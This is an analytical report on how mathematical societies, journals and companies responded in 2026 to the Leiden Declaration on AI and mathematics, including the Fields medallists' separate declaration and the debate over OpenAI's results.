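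Because the committees were involved early, the IMU could endorse an eleven-page text on its first day. It had probably decided by the end of May, when it was preparing the newsletter. Sorger does not say whether either committee voted or asked the drafters for changes. In his circular, he informed the adhering organisations of the decision but did not ask them to approve it. The endorsement is therefore the official position of the IMU's leadership, but it is weak evidence of what mathematicians in the member countries thought, since most had not yet seen the text.

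In the editorial for the International Mathematical Union, Sorger called the Declaration "a timely, serious and balanced contribution" to a discussion that was only beginning. He considered two risks especially important. One was that mathematicians would deal with companies on unequal terms. Access to powerful tools and computing is already uneven, and he thought this could create new inequalities between countries, between institutions and even within research groups. The other was that some areas of mathematics would become fashionable simply because AI tools work well in them, which would be "a real loss of autonomy".

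Because of the first risk, Sorger gave particular weight to the recommendation that organisations help mathematicians who work with industry. He thought it unrealistic to pretend that every useful partnership would fully meet academic standards of openness, so mathematicians need guidance and a clear idea of the tradeoffs. This is more permissive than the Declaration, which tells them to enter only partnerships that respect its values. If a company offered a mathematician computing time but wouldn't reveal how its model works, Sorger would want the mathematician to get good advice before deciding, while a strict reading of the Declaration would probably rule the partnership out.

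Sorger summarised most of the recommendations but left out the demand that governments regulate the AI industry, as well as the passages on warfare and mass surveillance. The IMU endorsed the whole text, and Sorger neither rejected these parts nor argued for them. One reason may be that the IMU's members include countries with very different policies on AI. Leiden University had also cut the paragraph on warfare from its press release, so readers who knew the Declaration only through these two institutions would have thought it less political than it is.

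He did not expect "every colleague to agree with every sentence", and hoped the endorsement would lead to more debate in different fields and parts of the world. Other IMU officials also made clear they were not against AI. Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president, wrote of "new and exciting opportunities" in the endorsement on the Declaration's website. In the drafters' press release, Agricola saw "fantastic possibilities" in AI as a research assistant when used honestly, despite the complaint about a "total mess" that Leiden University left out. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, a British society, also published the release.

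### Endorsement, support and announcement

The Leiden Declaration news page and the website's list of endorsements mention more than a dozen institutions. Together with the societies' own notices, they show several degrees of support:

| Position | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Formal endorsement | IMU; Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM); Mathlib Initiative; Royal Dutch Mathematical Society |
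| "Other institutional support" | Mexican, Turkish and Norwegian mathematical societies; Rényi Institute |
| Endorsement in an editorial | *Nature* |
| Welcome | Apparently the Edinburgh Mathematical Society |
| Announcement | London Mathematical Society; Academy for the Mathematical Sciences; Isaac Newton Institute; Institute of Mathematics and its Applications; seven universities |
| Decision not to endorse | European Mathematical Society |

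Two of the four formal endorsements come from organisations whose directors were involved early. Jeremy Avigad, who directs ICARM at Carnegie Mellon University, was a confirmed workshop participant and provided a quotation for the press release. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, was one of the workshop's organisers. Their support is less surprising than that of the Dutch society, but it shows that organisations devoted to formalization could accept the text. The Mathlib Initiative also has a direct interest in one of the working group's complaints, that companies use libraries of formal proofs as training data.

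In the statements quoted on the website of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, ICARM calls the Declaration "an important first step" and the Mathlib Initiative calls it a "starting point for a discussion". The Dutch society goes further and embraces its values "wholeheartedly". None of the quoted statements commits its institution to a particular rule or adds provisions of its own, though the working group had invited professional organisations to add them.

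The meaning of "other institutional support" is less clear. The website does not quote the four institutions in this group or explain how their support differs from an endorsement. One of them, the Rényi Institute, published a long, favourable article on 30 June, which included an interview with Bryna Kra, one of the drafters, and reported that several of the institute's researchers had signed. Kra said that the institute's opinion counted because it sets the direction for mathematics in Hungary. But the article does not state that the institute itself endorses the text. Its support may amount to publicity and individual signatures, though it could also have written to the working group separately.

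The institute also named the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics as an endorser, but the Declaration's website does not list it. The mistake probably arose because Peter Scholze, a director there, praised the Declaration in a personal statement. The American Mathematical Society, which Kra led until 2025, is not listed either, although according to the Rényi Institute the society publicised the Declaration in several venues, and its *Notices* published an article about it in September.

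The London Mathematical Society's notice of 2 June, titled *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, neutrally summarises the Declaration's concerns and recommendations, attributes them to "the authors", and ends with a link to the society's own policy on AI and publications. Another notice with the same title begins "The EMS welcomes" and calls the Declaration "timely and important". Judging by its British academic web address, this EMS appears to be the Edinburgh Mathematical Society, not the European Mathematical Society, which uses the same abbreviation and took a much more reserved position.

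The university announcements are the weakest evidence of support. All seven come from universities where at least one of the sixteen authors works or has a fellowship, and universities routinely publicise what their staff do.

*Nature* had no such connection. In an editorial on 18 June, quoted by Leiden University, its editors wrote that the journal "wholeheartedly endorses both the declaration process and its conclusions" and that the discussion should now spread to other fields. This went further than most mathematical societies did, and the editors endorsed the process even though the working group had published no drafts. An editorial expresses the editors' opinion and does not by itself change what a journal requires from authors.

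### Why the European Mathematical Society did not endorse

The European Mathematical Society took two months to reach a position. On 5 August its Executive Committee published a statement, again titled *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The committee recognised "the wide range of views within the mathematical community" and said its own discussions had reflected this diversity. As a further reason for caution, it said that AI's role in mathematics is changing rapidly and that its long-term effects on research, education and communication are still emerging.

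The committee agreed that the Declaration "appropriately highlights several challenges and potential risks", but thought the discussion would also benefit from continued attention to the opportunities AI may create, so it decided not to formally endorse the text. It did not want this decision to be read as diminishing the importance of the issues, and called the Declaration a valuable contribution to an essential discussion.

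The criticism about opportunities is mild but accurate. The Declaration mentions enthusiasm for new discoveries in its preamble and welcomes researchers from other disciplines, but it lists five threats and has no matching list of benefits. In June, Leiden University reported a similar objection from people who thought science should embrace AI for the opportunities it creates, and reported that others felt the Declaration did not go far enough. A committee with members from both groups would have had trouble agreeing on an endorsement.

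Rapid change is a weaker argument. It is a good reason not to commit to detailed rules about particular tools, but most of the recommendations are more general. Authors can disclose the software they use and check their references however good AI becomes. The committee names no recommendation that it rejects, so readers cannot tell whether its members disagreed about authorship, regulation, peer-reviewed journals or only the tone.

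The IMU and the European society both saw opportunities in AI, expected mathematicians to disagree and wanted the discussion to continue. Sorger thought the disagreement showed why the Declaration was useful, whereas the European committee cited the disagreement as a reason not to endorse it. They may have had different ideas of what an endorsement means. An institution can endorse a text that divides its members if endorsing it means recommending it for discussion, but waiting is safer if endorsing it means speaking for them.

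The committee did not report a vote or survey of the society's members, and neither did the IMU. The "wide range of views" is the committee's impression, probably a well-informed one, but it does not show how many European mathematicians supported or opposed the Declaration. The news page, which the working group describes as curated, does not mention the society's decision. Readers who relied on it would think institutions were more united than they were.

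### The congress and the Fields Institute panels

The IMU gave the Declaration a place at its International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. On Sunday 26 July, Jim Portegies, the convener, presented it in a panel on challenges for mathematical research and publishing. Sorger had invited colleagues to discuss the questions in an open forum. Lynn Heller was due to speak in the same panel about fraudulent publishing in mathematics. The two topics fit together because both AI and fraud can produce papers that look sound and take up referees' time. But the pairing also suggests that the IMU treated the Declaration as largely about research and publishing, and less about warfare or regulation.

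In the autumn, the Fields Institute planned one-hour online sessions on how to apply the recommendations. Each would cover two or three related recommendations, with two or three speakers and the institute's director as moderator. Audience members could bring their own cases and disagreements. This format suits recommendations that sound simple but are hard to apply. For instance, a mathematician may agree to disclose AI use but not know whether to mention a chatbot that only corrected the grammar.

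The first session, on 22 September, covered both disclosure and the choice of tools. Bartosz Naskręcki, who co-wrote the Declaration, was on the panel with Jared Lichtman of Stanford University and Misha Belkin of the University of California San Diego. The two topics go well together because a researcher who uses a proprietary model may be unable to disclose how it works. The institute had scheduled the session on reviewing for 6 October, the day OpenAI happened to release its 722 papers. The panellists had no authority to settle the details for journals or universities.

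### OpenAI's reply

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten new results in the kind of publication the working group had complained about. According to the Leiden Declaration news page, the company used the announcement to express "deep respect and understanding" for people concerned about AI's impact on mathematics, including signers of the Declaration.

The acknowledgement does show that the Declaration had reached one of the companies it was about, but it's less clear that the Declaration influenced what the company did. On 8 September OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe in *After Math* how the announcement set off a debate over credit and over what humans and machines had each contributed. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, compared the moment to Garry Kasparov's defeat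 by the chess computer Deep Blue.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days later, 25 Fields Medalists published their own declaration. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, wrote that it grew out of discussions among the signatories over the previous week. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, connects it to the Navier–Stokes announcement, and the timing surely fits. But if Tao's "week" is exact, the discussions began a few days before the announcement. The declaration doesn't mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes and refers to developments "over the last few months", so the announcement probably added urgency to an existing concern.

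None of the 25 medallists was an author of the Leiden Declaration, although two, Scholze and Terence Tao, had publicly supported it. Their authority as a group is also of a different kind, since they include Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, and Yu Deng, who won it in 2026, but no historians, philosophers or doctoral students. Tao said it was unfortunate that the medallists had no time for a more consultative process like the one in Leiden.

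| | Leiden Declaration | Fields medallists' declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Sixteen workshop participants, including three from the humanities and social sciences | 25 Fields medallists |
| Preparation | Eight months, with outside comments | About a week, without a similar consultation |
| Main complaint | AI threatens five values of mathematics | Companies' goals conflict with those of mathematicians |
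| Requests | 23 recommendations and a section on commercial AI | A general call to address the problem urgently |

The medallists argued that solving a problem is a means to understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors likewise give students problems mainly to develop their skills. If an AI company treats solving problems as the goal, it can produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, and students may lose the problems they would have learned from. The medallists warned that mass-producing "true/false" statements in this way could "destroy fertile ground".

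This objection is more fundamental than the one in the Leiden Declaration. The declaration criticises how companies announce and credit their results, so a company could answer many of its complaints by publishing careful papers with full references. The medallists also complain about rushed announcements and missing citations, but they call the whole push to use mathematical problems as benchmarks "detrimental to the science of mathematics", an objection that better papers would not answer. Yet they ask for less than the declaration does. They want mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently but don't say how, so the Leiden text is much more useful to an editor who needs a policy.

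The medallists' text still attracted more than 7,000 signatures within a week, far more than the Leiden Declaration had gained by late November. It was shorter, had famous authors, and came out when many mathematicians were angry. Tao's position had also changed. Howlett reports that in September Tao called his OpenAI video "that infamous advertisement" and thought the situation had become much worse.

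Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, signed neither declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and so on. He noticed that doing this with *n*th powers always leads to a constant, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* (6 for cubes). This did not prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials.

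Gowers objected to the claim that problem-solving is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians see it that way, but others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He did not want to suggest that the first group's temperament was wrong. He also worried that the community might become "bitterly divided", and stressed that he did not belong to an opposing camp. His objection concerned mathematicians' motives more than the effects of AI, and he agreed that the field was facing a crisis.

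Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind was more critical, predicting in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well" because ideas of proof and understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in a similar way. That is plausible for a few important proofs, but the medallists are concerned about the pace and whether enough people will still be willing to do the work.

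### Advice that OpenAI could ignore

OpenAI had meanwhile approached some mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they formed an independent group instead. On 21 September the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced nine unpaid members, including Gowers, Tillmann of the IMU and Martin Hairer, one of the 25 medallists. Their immediate task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results from its internal model. They could publish recommendations but had no say in the company's decisions.

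OpenAI released the papers on 6 October. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics, which concerned mathematicians had launched in September, responded with its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's "central premise", that leading AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. The accusation is not entirely fair as a criticism of the release, since the model had already produced the results and the group's task was to advise on publishing them. But it shows that OpenAI's willingness to consult mathematicians had done little to reassure some of them.

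The Leiden group had recommended that professional organisations prepare to become involved when someone claims major results by unconventional means. The advisory group does something very similar, but it did not mention the Declaration when it introduced itself, and it says it formed because OpenAI asked for advice. There is little basis for counting it as an effect of the Declaration.

### Has anyone changed a rule?

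The news page does not list any journal, society or funder that has changed a rule because of the Declaration. The working group would have had good reason to announce such a change, so the omission is some evidence that no prominent one had occurred. It doesn't rule out smaller changes, since a journal can revise its instructions to authors without saying why.

Even a new disclosure rule would be hard to trace to the Declaration because, as the working group notes, many journals, publishers and professional organisations already had guidelines. The London Mathematical Society, for example, already had a policy to link to on the day the Declaration appeared, so that policy cannot have been a response to the published text. An effect would be evident only if a journal cited the Declaration or adopted a distinctive part of it, such as a section on computational resources. Six months is also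 a short time for institutions to act; the Dutch Research Council signed DORA six years after its publication.

In June the Rényi Institute, the mathematics section of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and the János Bolyai Mathematical Society were planning a joint autumn event to discuss guidelines for Hungarian organisations and researchers in light of the Declaration. Leiden University quotes a social media user who intended to spend the first week of a class on it. Neither plan changes any rules, though national guidelines could.

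The Dutch plans are more detailed. AIM, a Dutch network of researchers on AI and mathematics, invited mathematicians in the Netherlands to its *AI4Math Workshop* in Amsterdam on 4 December 2026 to discuss a draft vision of mathematics with AI, which the organisers want to develop into a published document. They name both declarations as starting points, but their topics differ from the Leiden text. One topic is the humanity of mathematics, a broader phrase than the "humanity of authorship" that the Leiden group asks mathematicians to affirm, and one that avoids the dispute over who can be an author. Another is how to "overhaul" publishing and reviewing, which suggests more change than the Leiden group's demand that mathematicians keep using peer-reviewed outlets. The organisers include Portegies and Olivia Muthsam of the Dutch Research Council, so someone from a major funder is taking part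 in the discussion, although this does not commit the council to new conditions for its grants.
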